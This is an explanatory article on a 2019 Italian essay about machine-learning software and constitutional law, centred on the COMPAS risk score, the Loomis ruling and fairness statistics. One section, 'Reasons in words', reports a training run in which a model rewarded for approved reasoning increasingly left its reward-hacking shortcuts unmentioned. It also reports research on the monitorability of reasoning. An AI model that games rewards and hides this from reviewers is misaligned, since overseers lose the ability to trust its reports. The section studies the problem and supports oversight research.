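# Andrea Simoncini and Samir Suweis on AI's paradigm shift and constitutional law

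## The essay, its authors and its central claim

"Il cambio di paradigma nell'intelligenza artificiale e il suo impatto sul diritto costituzionale" ("The paradigm shift in artificial intelligence and its impact on constitutional law") is a 2019 essay by Andrea Simoncini, an Italian constitutional lawyer, and Samir Suweis, a physicist. Their central claim is that constitutional law needs new principles to deal with the software that courts and public offices have begun to consult when they make decisions about people. Software once applied rules that a programmer had written, but much of the newer kind works out its own criteria from data.

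### A lawyer and a physicist

Simoncini is full professor of constitutional law at the University of Florence. Suweis took a degree in physics at Padua in 2008 and a doctorate in environmental engineering at Lausanne in 2011. He applies the physics of complex systems to hydrology, ecology and biology, according to his University of Padua staff page, *Samir Simon Suweis*. By the dates in his curriculum vitae, Suweis (2025), he was a fixed-term researcher in Padua's physics department until June 2019 and an assistant professor after that. The technical half of the essay therefore comes from a scientist whose main subject is ecosystems, but his field shares a good deal of mathematics with machine learning, since both try to estimate from many observations how something with very many interacting parts will behave.

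Suweis and Simoncini both spoke at a seminar in the law department at Udine on 15 March 2018. The poster, Università di Udine's *Soggettività, responsabilità, normatività 4.0* (2018), lists a talk by Suweis on AI and big data (very large collections of digital records) as "un cambio di paradigma" (a paradigm shift). It lists one by Simoncini on the role of constitutional law, starting from the case of COMPAS, commercial software that some US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Together, the two talks roughly match the outline of the essay. It is fairly safe to infer that the essay grew out of the seminar, because Agata Amato Mangiameli, who also spoke that afternoon, published Amato (2019), *Algoritmi e big data. Dalla carta sulla robotica*, directly after theirs in the same journal issue.

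Elvio Ancona introduced the seminar that brought together Simoncini, a constitutional lawyer, and Suweis, a physicist. In *Soggettività, responsabilità, normatività 4.0. Profili filosofico-giuridici dell'intelligenza artificiale. Introduzione*, Ancona (2019) argues that AI can be an object of legal rules and decisions and perhaps also a subject of them, and that considering both possibilities requires technical expertise, knowledge of law and some philosophy. In the abstract of their joint essay, Simoncini and Suweis go further and claim that only interdisciplinary approaches can meet the challenges of AI effectively. "Only" is a strong word, but the claim has a practical basis. A lawyer who does not know how a risk score is produced cannot tell whether seeing the program's source code would help a defendant. A physicist can measure how often the score is wrong, and for whom, but has no professional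 basis for saying which errors a court may accept.

### Publication and contents

The essay appeared in issue 1/2019 of *Rivista di filosofia del diritto*, a legal philosophy journal from the Bologna publisher Il Mulino. The constitutional lawyer Simone Penasa, in *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia* (2022), gives the pages as 87 to 105, which is consistent with Amato's article starting on page 107. Before publication, Simoncini had announced the essay for a different journal, the *Rivista internazionale di filosofia del diritto*.

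The University of Padua's research archive holds an abstract under the English title *The Artificial Intelligence Paradigm Shift and Its Impact on Constitutional Law* (Suweis 2019). According to the abstract, Simoncini and Suweis give an overview of the paradigm shift in AI and then consider what it implies for law. They use the COMPAS case to show what is troubling about AI in judicial decisions, and end with some fundamental principles for "a new constitutional law of the cybernetic era".

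The essay does not seem to be available in open access. The journal's licence, as printed at the start of Sartor's *Introduzione* (2020) in a later issue, allows only private and personal use. The public evidence of the essay's contents consists of its abstract and three references in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("the unconstitutional algorithm"), an article that Simoncini published alone in the same year, 2019. He cites the joint essay on the development of information technology from digitisation to big data, on the paradigm shift itself, and where he argues that an algorithm may discriminate, and so be unconstitutional, even if people can understand it and a human being takes the final decision.

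### Written rules and learned criteria

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite, ordered series of steps that turns an input into a result. Simoncini connects this idea with a view of knowledge he calls reductionist, which holds that any complex problem, including human intelligence, can be reduced to a finite, ordered series of simpler problems.

In a rule-based system, programmers write the steps that determine the result. Suppose a town uses a computer program to allocate nursery places. The program gives a child two points for each sibling already at the nursery and three if both parents work, and the children with the highest totals get places. A parent whose child doesn't get one can ask for the rule, redo the sum and complain that the sum is wrong or the rule is unfair. From the mid-1950s to the end of the 1980s, most AI research followed this pattern on a larger scale. Researchers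 represented knowledge in symbols that people could read and wrote explicit steps for reasoning over them.

Machine learning starts from a different situation, in which nobody knows the rule. Suppose that a court service wants to estimate which defendants will commit another offence within two years. Engineers collect the records of past defendants, each with some facts (age, number of earlier convictions) and with the outcome, reoffended or not. These records are the training data. The engineers then choose a general formula and leave part of it blank. A common and simple one is

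p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

In this formula, each x is a fact about the defendant, p is the estimated probability of a new offence, and each w is a weight that determines how much the fact beside it counts. A procedure, rather than the programmers, sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the values of p come as close as possible to the outcomes in the records. The finished weights are the learned criteria. If, for example, one earlier conviction counts as much as being six years younger, that equivalence comes from the data and no official chose it.

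People still choose which facts go in, which records serve as examples and which event counts as "reoffending" (an arrest or a conviction, for instance). But a calculation now determines how those facts lead to a verdict, whereas in the nursery program a person decided that.

The formula produces a probability. If p is 0.7 and the formula works well, about seven in ten people with such a record go on to reoffend. This doesn't show whether this defendant will be among them, or what the cause would be. Simoncini stresses the lack of a cause. Algorithms of this type are designed to estimate how probable an event is, as accurately as possible, without explaining why it would happen. Nobody minds this in a weather forecast, but it is harder to accept in a prison sentence, for which lawyers expect reasons.

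Opacity means that the people a system affects, or even its makers, cannot tell why it gave a result. It can result from secrecy, as when a company keeps its formula a trade secret, or from complexity. A patient reader can see what drives the score in a formula with five weights. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such formulas, with thousands or billions of weights, and a printout of them all explains very little. A judge can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but such an order does nothing about complexity, and much of the later argument depends on which kind of opacity a given piece of software has. Both kinds are usually described as a "black box", a term Simoncini takes from a 2015 book by the American lawyer Frank Pasquale.

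In his fullest statement of the argument he made with Suweis, Simoncini writes that a large part of the new generation of algorithms uses machine learning to produce its own criteria of inference, as well as deducing consequences from axioms the programmer fixed beforehand. He adds that in many cases the programmers cannot understand those criteria.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the phrase "paradigm shift" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for the moment when a scientific community gives up one shared framework of problems, methods and standards for another. AI fits this description loosely. Learning methods gained ground from the 1990s and then took the lead, but a great deal of administrative software still runs on written rules, and researchers have also worked on combining the two approaches. Simoncini's wording, "a large part", is consistent with this.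 The essay's title is stronger than the legal argument requires. The argument requires only that some of the software that affects people's rights has learned its criteria, and which software has done so is a question of fact to be decided case by case.

### What constitutional law has to do with it

Constitutional law sets up public power, limits it and protects the rights of individuals against it. In *The Constitutional Dimension of AI* (2026), Simoncini argues that it has always adapted its rules as power has evolved. From the end of the eighteenth century, it used statutes passed by parliament to limit the power of the absolute monarch. After the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, the state and its statutes had themselves become the danger. Post-war constitutions responded by standing above ordinary legislation, and courts can enforce them against a parliamentary majority.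 He believes that technology has now produced a further form of power, which is the same whether a government or a company holds it.

The abstract's phrase "cybernetic era" draws on Simoncini's idea of cybernetic power. The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined "cybernetics" in 1948 for the study of control and communication in machines and living things, from the Greek word for a ship's pilot. The Latin word for government has the same root, and Simoncini emphasises the connection. Etymology proves nothing about power, however, so the idea depends on its definition. In 2019 he defined cybernetic power rather loosely, as the technical power people exercise by owning and using machines that run on algorithms. By 2026 he had narrowed it to the ability to govern human behaviour by controlling the flow of information. He has kept the term in the title of a recent Italian article, *Potere cibernetico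 e futuro del diritto costituzionale*.

Two older guarantees matter more for the cases that follow. The first is known in the United States as due process. Under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, neither the federal government nor a state may take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The person must at least learn the case against them and have a chance to answer it. European law protects much the same thing as the right to a fair trial.

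The duty to give reasons is the other guarantee. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Simoncini mistakenly cites as article 42, obliges the administration to hear people before taking a measure that would harm them, to let them see their file and to give reasons for its decision. In Italy, law no. 241 of 1990 imposes the duty on public offices, and article 111 of the Constitution imposes it on judges. Written reasons help the losing side judge whether an appeal is worthwhile and give the appeal court something to check. Having to write them also disciplines the decision-maker.

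The nursery program provides reasons with almost no extra work, since the rule it applies is the reason for its decision. Giving reasons is harder when a system learns its criteria. The explanation "Your score was high because the weights made it high" would be true, but no defendant could use it.

### The essay among its neighbours

Simoncini and Suweis were early in seeking constitutional principles for AI, but others were doing the same. Massimo Luciani had published "La decisione giudiziaria robotica", on the robotic judicial decision, in 2018. In October of that year the association of Italian constitutional lawyers held a seminar on AI and law in Parma, the first in a project on constitutionalism and the challenges of the future. Simoncini contributed to the proceedings, *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto*. The first 2019 issue of *BioLaw Journal* had a section on the subject, which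 opens with D'Aloia (2019), *Il diritto verso "il mondo nuovo". Le sfide dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, and includes Simoncini's companion article. In *Potenzialità e sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), Carlo Casonato drew on the collected papers to propose his own constitutional principles and called for precise and direct human responsibility.

Others were also calling for work across disciplines. Later in 2019, BioLaw Journal's *Online first* (2019) announced three papers from the Fondazione Leonardo as groundwork for an interdisciplinary debate on AI. Those papers covered the legal, ethical and technological sides separately, whereas Simoncini, a lawyer, and Suweis, a physicist, had to agree on a single argument, which is harder.

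A few years after the essay appeared, Penasa cites it in discussing what autonomous systems do to the nature of judging and to the role of the judge in a constitutional state. His footnote lists Italian constitutional scholarship on the question, without claiming to be complete. Simoncini and Suweis come second, after Luciani and ahead of Filippo Donati, Carlo Colapietro and Antonio Moretti, D'Aloia and Casonato. Penasa thus counts the essay as constitutional scholarship without commenting on the fact that a physicist wrote half of it. Its place in the list is limited evidence of its standing, however, and when Penasa needs Simoncini on a particular point, such as the facts of the COMPAS case, he cites the companion article.

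The other writers cited in that footnote held differing views. According to Penasa, Luciani examined the motives for bringing machines into court (reducing the workload, efficiency and legal certainty) and distinguished between completely and partially replacing a human being. Casonato opposed replacing the judge but favoured AI as a support that the judge must weigh. Penasa wants a "realist" position between the serene and the apocalyptic, and he is confident that the legal order can foresee a robot judge and, if necessary, prevent one. The abstract of the joint essay is more anxious, describing "radical transformations" that are proceeding "at great speed". It also starts from a more basic issue than whether the judge is a human or a machine. If Simoncini and Suweis are right about learned criteria, even a human judge who only consults the software has a problem, because the judge may be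 unable to say what the advice is based on.

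## The argument: what changes for law when software learns from data

Simoncini's companion article begins with Oedipus. Following the jurist Sabino Cassese, Simoncini thinks the gravest fault of Laius and Oedipus was that they let an unexplained prediction guide them. He remarks that the oracle at Delphi is always right but never gives reasons. A judge who relies on a score without knowing its basis does something similar, even if the score is accurate.

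### From axioms to probabilities

In their joint essay, Simoncini and Suweis set out the technical premise that much of the newer software learns its own criteria. The legal argument that follows from it appears under Simoncini's name alone.

Simoncini and Suweis start from the word "logic" in European data-protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Simoncini asks what this right presupposes. Logic usually means a chain of inductions or deductions, normally linked by causes, that another person can retrace and check. Learning systems supply only a probability. He concludes that asking for the logic of a neural network's decision might make no sense, because there may be no such logic to disclose.

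He does not deny that such a system may decide reasonably, in the sense that its results suit their purpose. But he argues that it is not "razionabile", a word he adapts from canon law for something people can follow by rational criteria. He also draws on a theory from the legal philosophers Francesco Viola, Giuseppe Zaccaria and Baldassare Pastore, which holds that a legal act binds people because it gives them a persuasive reason to act. If the act gives no such reason, it is hard to see why anyone should obey it.

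Many lawyers would reject that last step. Legal positivists hold that a rule binds because a competent body enacted it, so people must drive on the right whether or not they are persuaded of the rule's merits. The argument does not need this step, because Italian judges and officials have a duty to give reasons whichever theory of legal obligation is true.

Some of the technical detail is also imprecise. Simoncini lists fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, alongside neural networks as a case where a logic may be missing. But engineers usually write the rules of a fuzzy system themselves ("if the room is rather warm, run the fan fairly fast"), and anyone can read them. He also describes the newer algorithms as non-deterministic, but once training has fixed the weights, a scoring formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, even if that answer expresses a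 probability.

### A rule and a score

In this invented example, a court must decide which defendants to place under close supervision. At first it applies a rule written by the justice ministry: one point for each prior arrest, two more for anyone under 30, and supervision from six points upwards. As with the nursery places, anyone can redo the sum. A defendant can also ask the ministry why being under 30 adds two points, and the ministry should be able to give a reason, even if it is a bad one. Many legal systems treat youth as a ground for leniency, so a defence lawyer could use that to argue against the two points.

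Later the court replaces the rule with a formula that engineers have fitted to the records of past defendants, where the outcome is a new arrest within two years:

log-odds = −1 + 0.3 × (prior arrests) − 0.04 × (age − 30)

The weighted sum inside the earlier formula for p is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it does not. The formula turns the log-odds into a probability.

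| Defendant | Written rule | Fitted log-odds | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, four arrests | 4 + 2 = 6 points | −1 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | about 60% |
| Aged 45, four arrests | 4 points | −1 + 1.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | about 40% |

If the court supervises everyone above 50%, the rule and the formula agree about these two people. The gap between 60% and 40% comes entirely from age. One arrest counts as much as being 7.5 years younger (0.3 divided by 0.04), and the engineers can only explain that figure by saying that these weights fitted the records best.

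That reply describes a correlation. Imagine two men of 30 who have each committed eight offences. One lives in the north of the city, where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the other lives in the south, where they make an arrest for a quarter. The northerner therefore has four arrests and the southerner two. Their scores are about 55% and 40%, and the court supervises only the northerner. The scores may well forecast arrests correctly, because the police will presumably go on arresting more people in the north. But they give the court no good reason to treat the two men differently, since the gap between the scores comes from the policing.

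The weights also depend on which other variables are in the formula. If the engineers add employment, the weight on age may shrink, because young people are more often out of work and part of the apparent effect of age was an effect of unemployment. Both versions may predict about equally well, so the 0.04 weight on age does not measure the effect of being young.

On causation, Simoncini cites *The Book of Why* (2018) by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, which separates what people observe from what would happen if somebody intervened. Legal reasons often concern what would have happened, for example that a sentence would have been lighter without the last two burglaries. One can use the formula to calculate that the 25-year-old would have scored 45% with two arrests instead of four, but not to work out whether he would have been less dangerous if the police had not arrested him those other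 two times.

But courts relied on probabilities long before they had software. Simoncini himself calls legal presumptions the ancestors of automated prediction. In 1972 Italy's Constitutional Court accepted an automatic presumption that certain offenders whom courts had found insane were dangerous, reasoning that common experience made further crimes probable. A 1986 statute abolished such presumptions and required judges to establish the danger in each case. Both the objection to judging a person by a generalisation and the remedy of looking at the individual therefore predate machine learning. The generalisation behind a fitted score is harder to dispute than the 1972 presumption, which critics could state in a sentence.

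### Agent and instrument

Nobody chose the weight of 0.04, so it is fair to ask who is accountable for it. Simoncini himself extends the argument to this question. Law, like Aristotelian moral philosophy, distinguishes an agent, who starts a course of action, from an instrument, which contributes to the result without any discretion. Fault, intent, legal capacity and administrative discretion (an official's power to choose the means to an end set by statute) all presuppose this distinction. Until a few years ago, nobody would have thought of holding a car responsible for a pedestrian's death. But people now ask machines to make decisions they once asked them to carry out, and Simoncini believes this blurs the line between agent and instrument.

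He supports this with the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on robotics, which defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and implement them independently of external control. The resolution adds that traditional rules will not suffice when a robot decides autonomously, because they would not identify who must pay for the damage. This support is rather thin. The resolution makes non-binding recommendations to the European Commission, and it describes the autonomy as "purely technological", so a robot that has it may still be a very complicated tool. Simoncini includes that clause when he quotes the passage in 2019 and omits it in 2026.

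A legal system can assign liability without treating software as an agent. Pietropaoli (2022), in *Il dado e il cubo*, places responsibility for an unfair outcome on the individual who decided to rely on the tool. *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), an article in *BioLaw Journal*, likewise argues that existing rules can apply even when machine learning produces unpredictable results. Article 2052 of the Italian Civil Code is an old precedent. It makes an animal's owner liable for damage the animal does, even if it has escaped, unless the owner can prove that a chance event was to blame. Courts can apply this rule without considering the animal's intent, even though a dog is much more autonomous than a risk score.

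The EU has taken this route for products. Its Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that one is likely. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault by presuming in some cases that the fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

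By 2026 Simoncini had conceded that general tort law and compulsory insurance can deal with autonomous machines. He now argues that the important change is that the driver becomes a passenger, who picks the destination and leaves every later decision to the car. He also gives the example of a bank director who receives an applicant's credit score from an algorithm and needs a superior's authorisation to depart from it. The director still decides on the loan, but the procedure makes following the score much easier than departing from it.

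This is a better argument, and the limits of the new directive support it. Suppose the 25-year-old in the example spends a year under curfew because of a badly fitted weight. The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover loss of liberty, and discrimination alone does not trigger liability. Even a generous scheme would only pay him afterwards. To learn why the court supervised him, he would still need somebody who can read the criterion and defend it.

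### Learned but readable, written but hidden

The invented score came from data, yet it fits on one line and anyone with a calculator could check it, so software that learns from data is not always opaque. Simoncini's wording allows for this, since he says that programmers cannot understand the criteria "in many cases", but the contrast between old and new software tends to confuse two complaints. One is that people cannot see how a system reached its result, which is true of large neural networks. The other is that the result rests on correlations rather than reasons, which is true of every fitted score, even when people can see exactly how it was calculated. A law that allowed courts to use only short, published formulas would address the opacity, but the scores would still rest on correlations.

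Parliament could, however, debate the formula and enact it. The arithmetic would stay the same, but the formula's sponsors would have to defend the weight on age against the view that youth deserves leniency. This suggests that a number's origin matters less than whether anyone with authority has adopted it and will argue for it.

Written rules can be as opaque as learned ones if somebody hides them. After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used a private company's software to assign teachers to posts using the factors the law required. A teachers' union asked to see the program. According to Simoncini, the ministry refused, arguing that source code was not an administrative document and that intellectual property law protected it. In 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio rejected both arguments. The court did not consider it a problem that few people can read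 code, because professionals could read it and explain it. A court order was enough for the teachers because secrecy was the only obstacle to understanding the program.

A more awkward objection is that the reasons people give may be no better. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote that judges reach their decisions by a hunch and then look for reasoning to support it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that they had asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. If judges resemble these shoppers, requiring software to reveal what produced its output holds it to a standard that courts do not meet.

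This counts against Simoncini's view that a decision's logic is the route that actually led to it. It does less to weaken the case for requiring courts to give reasons. Whatever the judge was thinking, a written judgment, unlike a bare figure of 60%, commits the court to a ground that a higher court can check and that the next defendant can cite to demand the same treatment.

### Reasons in words

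In 2019 Simoncini worried about systems that give no reasons, but language models can produce written reasons on request. A court that asked one about the 25-year-old would get fluent paragraphs on his arrests, age and prospects. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The recent evidence is mixed on whether this text reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) alongside a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The report discusses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Researchers were looking for "reward hacking", which means earning a good mark through a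 shortcut instead of doing the task. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the written reasoning seems to have caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned.

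This was one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. The mechanism should still worry anyone who wants to write a duty of explanation into law. If developers train a model until reviewers approve of its explanations, they may get better explanations of the same decisions. Researchers at OpenAI expect the general problem to grow. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that improvements in base models help them reason without writing anything down, and that some kinds of training can increase their control over what they write. Both are imperfect measures of how reliable written reasoning is, but they suggest that models will become harder to check by reading their reasoning.

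Other researchers study the network itself rather than the text the model writes. For years many of them thought this nearly hopeless, because a single neuron (a small unit of the network) often seemed to have several unrelated functions. The best-known example, from a model that classified images, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread such cases. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that older image model were easy to interpret. In a model with ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them are.

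He calls this a working hypothesis, but two papers support it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that researchers can describe neurons in language models concisely and predict their behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what activates it. One neuron made the same simple contribution, the name "John", for two unrelated inputs: a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

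If these findings hold up, Simoncini was too pessimistic in suggesting that a neural network may have no logic to disclose. But the size of the models remains an obstacle. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs, for each word or piece of a word, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An expert would have to condense an explanation involving so many neurons before a defendant could use it, and the condensed version would again be somebody's account of the decision. It might show that "young", "four arrests" and "north side" had raised the estimate. As with the one-line formula, the defendant would then know what counted against him but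 would still need the court to explain why it should.

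## The test case: what the COMPAS court record and statistics show

The COMPAS case suits an essay written jointly by a lawyer and a physicist, though the abstract does not explain why Simoncini and Suweis chose it. The case involves a prison sentence, a constitutional complaint and a ruling by a state supreme court. Public records on thousands of defendants are also available for anyone who knows some statistics to analyse. The Italian teachers' software, Simoncini's other main example, led to a court ruling but no comparable data.

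COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, belongs to the American company Equivant, formerly Northpointe. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about a Swiss risk tool, COMPAS dates from the 1990s and produces a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions that officials ask defendants after arrest. The questions include whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs.

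### Eric Loomis's sentence

The facts of the case come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences, believing he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the court dismissed the other three charges but "read them in", so the judge could consider them at sentencing.

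The trial judge did not believe Loomis's story and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. Simoncini's account in the companion article omits the shooting, which leaves a computer's score as the most obvious reason Loomis got six years for taking a car and failing to stop.

Before the sentencing, corrections staff prepared a report on Loomis and attached his COMPAS scores, which were high for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning against using such scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them as sentencing factors anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison and five of supervision after release. The maximum was seventeen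 and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

### What the Wisconsin court allowed

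Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the answers. Simoncini reports that the defence asked for the source code and the trial court refused for this reason. Before the state supreme court, Loomis argued that the secrecy violated due process because he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also complained that using the score meant judging him as a member of a group and taking his sex into account.

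On accuracy, the Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that Loomis had received a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, including twelve earlier arrests. He could correct those answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. This meets only part of the complaint, because he could confirm the arrests but could not find out how much they had added to his score or whether the increase was justified.

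The court took the complaint about group data more seriously. Wisconsin's corrections department itself explained that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failure on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that letting such a score determine a sentence would raise due process problems. They thought a judge could consider the score alongside other information and was free to disregard it.

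Loomis and the state disagreed about how the software used sex. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers believed it only compared men with men and women with women. The court did not know which account was correct but approved both uses, reasoning that men and women reoffend at different rates and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. Loomis had not brought a constitutional equal protection claim, so the court did not decide that question.

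The justices unanimously upheld the sentence. A judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

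- the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the comparison is with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin;
- the tool was meant for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

Simoncini writes that the company has to supply these warnings, but the court's order concerns the presentence report.

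The warnings are honest but hard to apply, because a judge who learns that a score of 8 may be too high for a minority defendant still does not know how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that her colleagues' poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, although Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

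Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce if a judge can say afterwards that the score made no difference. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place and set no national precedent. Simoncini notes that the federal government's lawyers had admitted in a brief that such tools could raise constitutional questions, but argued that this sentence did not rest on the score alone.

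The case therefore establishes what one state's judges may do with a score they cannot inspect, but not whether Loomis's score was right. Even his later conduct could not settle that, because the score only estimates a probability. Only outcomes counted across many defendants can show how well the scores work.

### The Broward County audit

The investigative news organisation ProPublica made such a count in 2016 and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone the Broward County sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. "Reoffending" meant a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. The error rates cover 7,214 people. ProPublica counted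 scores of 5 or more as "higher risk", combining the company's medium and high categories.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
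| Reoffended, among those with higher scores | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had higher scores, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had low scores. Simoncini gives the false positive rate for white defendants as 25%. The correct figure is 23%, so his number slightly understates the gap between Black and white defendants. His other three rates match ProPublica's.

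The gap remains when only high scores are treated as a warning. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, it found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants had such a score.

The data contained a serious mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. A false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders cannot affect it. The figures of 63% and 59% in the last row of the table are more doubtful, because extra reoffenders raise them.

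ProPublica's audit compared COMPAS scores with later arrests, not with what judges did. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The audit can show that a score errs more often against one group, but not that any judge followed it. *Algorithmic fairness*, an article from August 2025, describes the errors and adds that, as a result, more white reoffenders than Black ones got lighter sentences or parole, though ProPublica had not measured this.

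### Two kinds of fairness

Northpointe replied that COMPAS treated the two groups alike, because a higher score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both. The last row of the table broadly supports this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended. A judge would have had no reason to interpret a score of 7 differently based on the defendant's race.

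Both sides had described the same scores correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that their two standards conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Call the share of a group that reoffends p (the base rate). Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then

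FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool's positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in two groups but the rate of reoffending (p) differs, its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) cannot both be the same. For example, suppose that in each group 60% of the people flagged reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. The tool would seem to treat the groups identically.

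| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 40% of flags are wrong. The group with more reoffenders has more people flagged, and therefore more wrongly flagged. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

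In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping the meaning of a higher score the same for both groups. A court could instead set a higher cutoff for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race, which American constitutional law rarely permits.

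Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores on a scale. They considered three conditions. Each score should mean the same probability of reoffending in both groups, reoffenders should have the same average score in both, and so should non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to any way of assigning risk, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict.

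The false positives still do harm. If a court added one year to the sentence of everyone with a higher score, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended, according to Chouldechova's formula for average penalties and ProPublica's rates. Northpointe's standard suits an official interpreting a score, while ProPublica's addresses the complaint of someone the score has wronged. A legislature or a court has to choose between the two standards because the choice cannot be settled mathematically.

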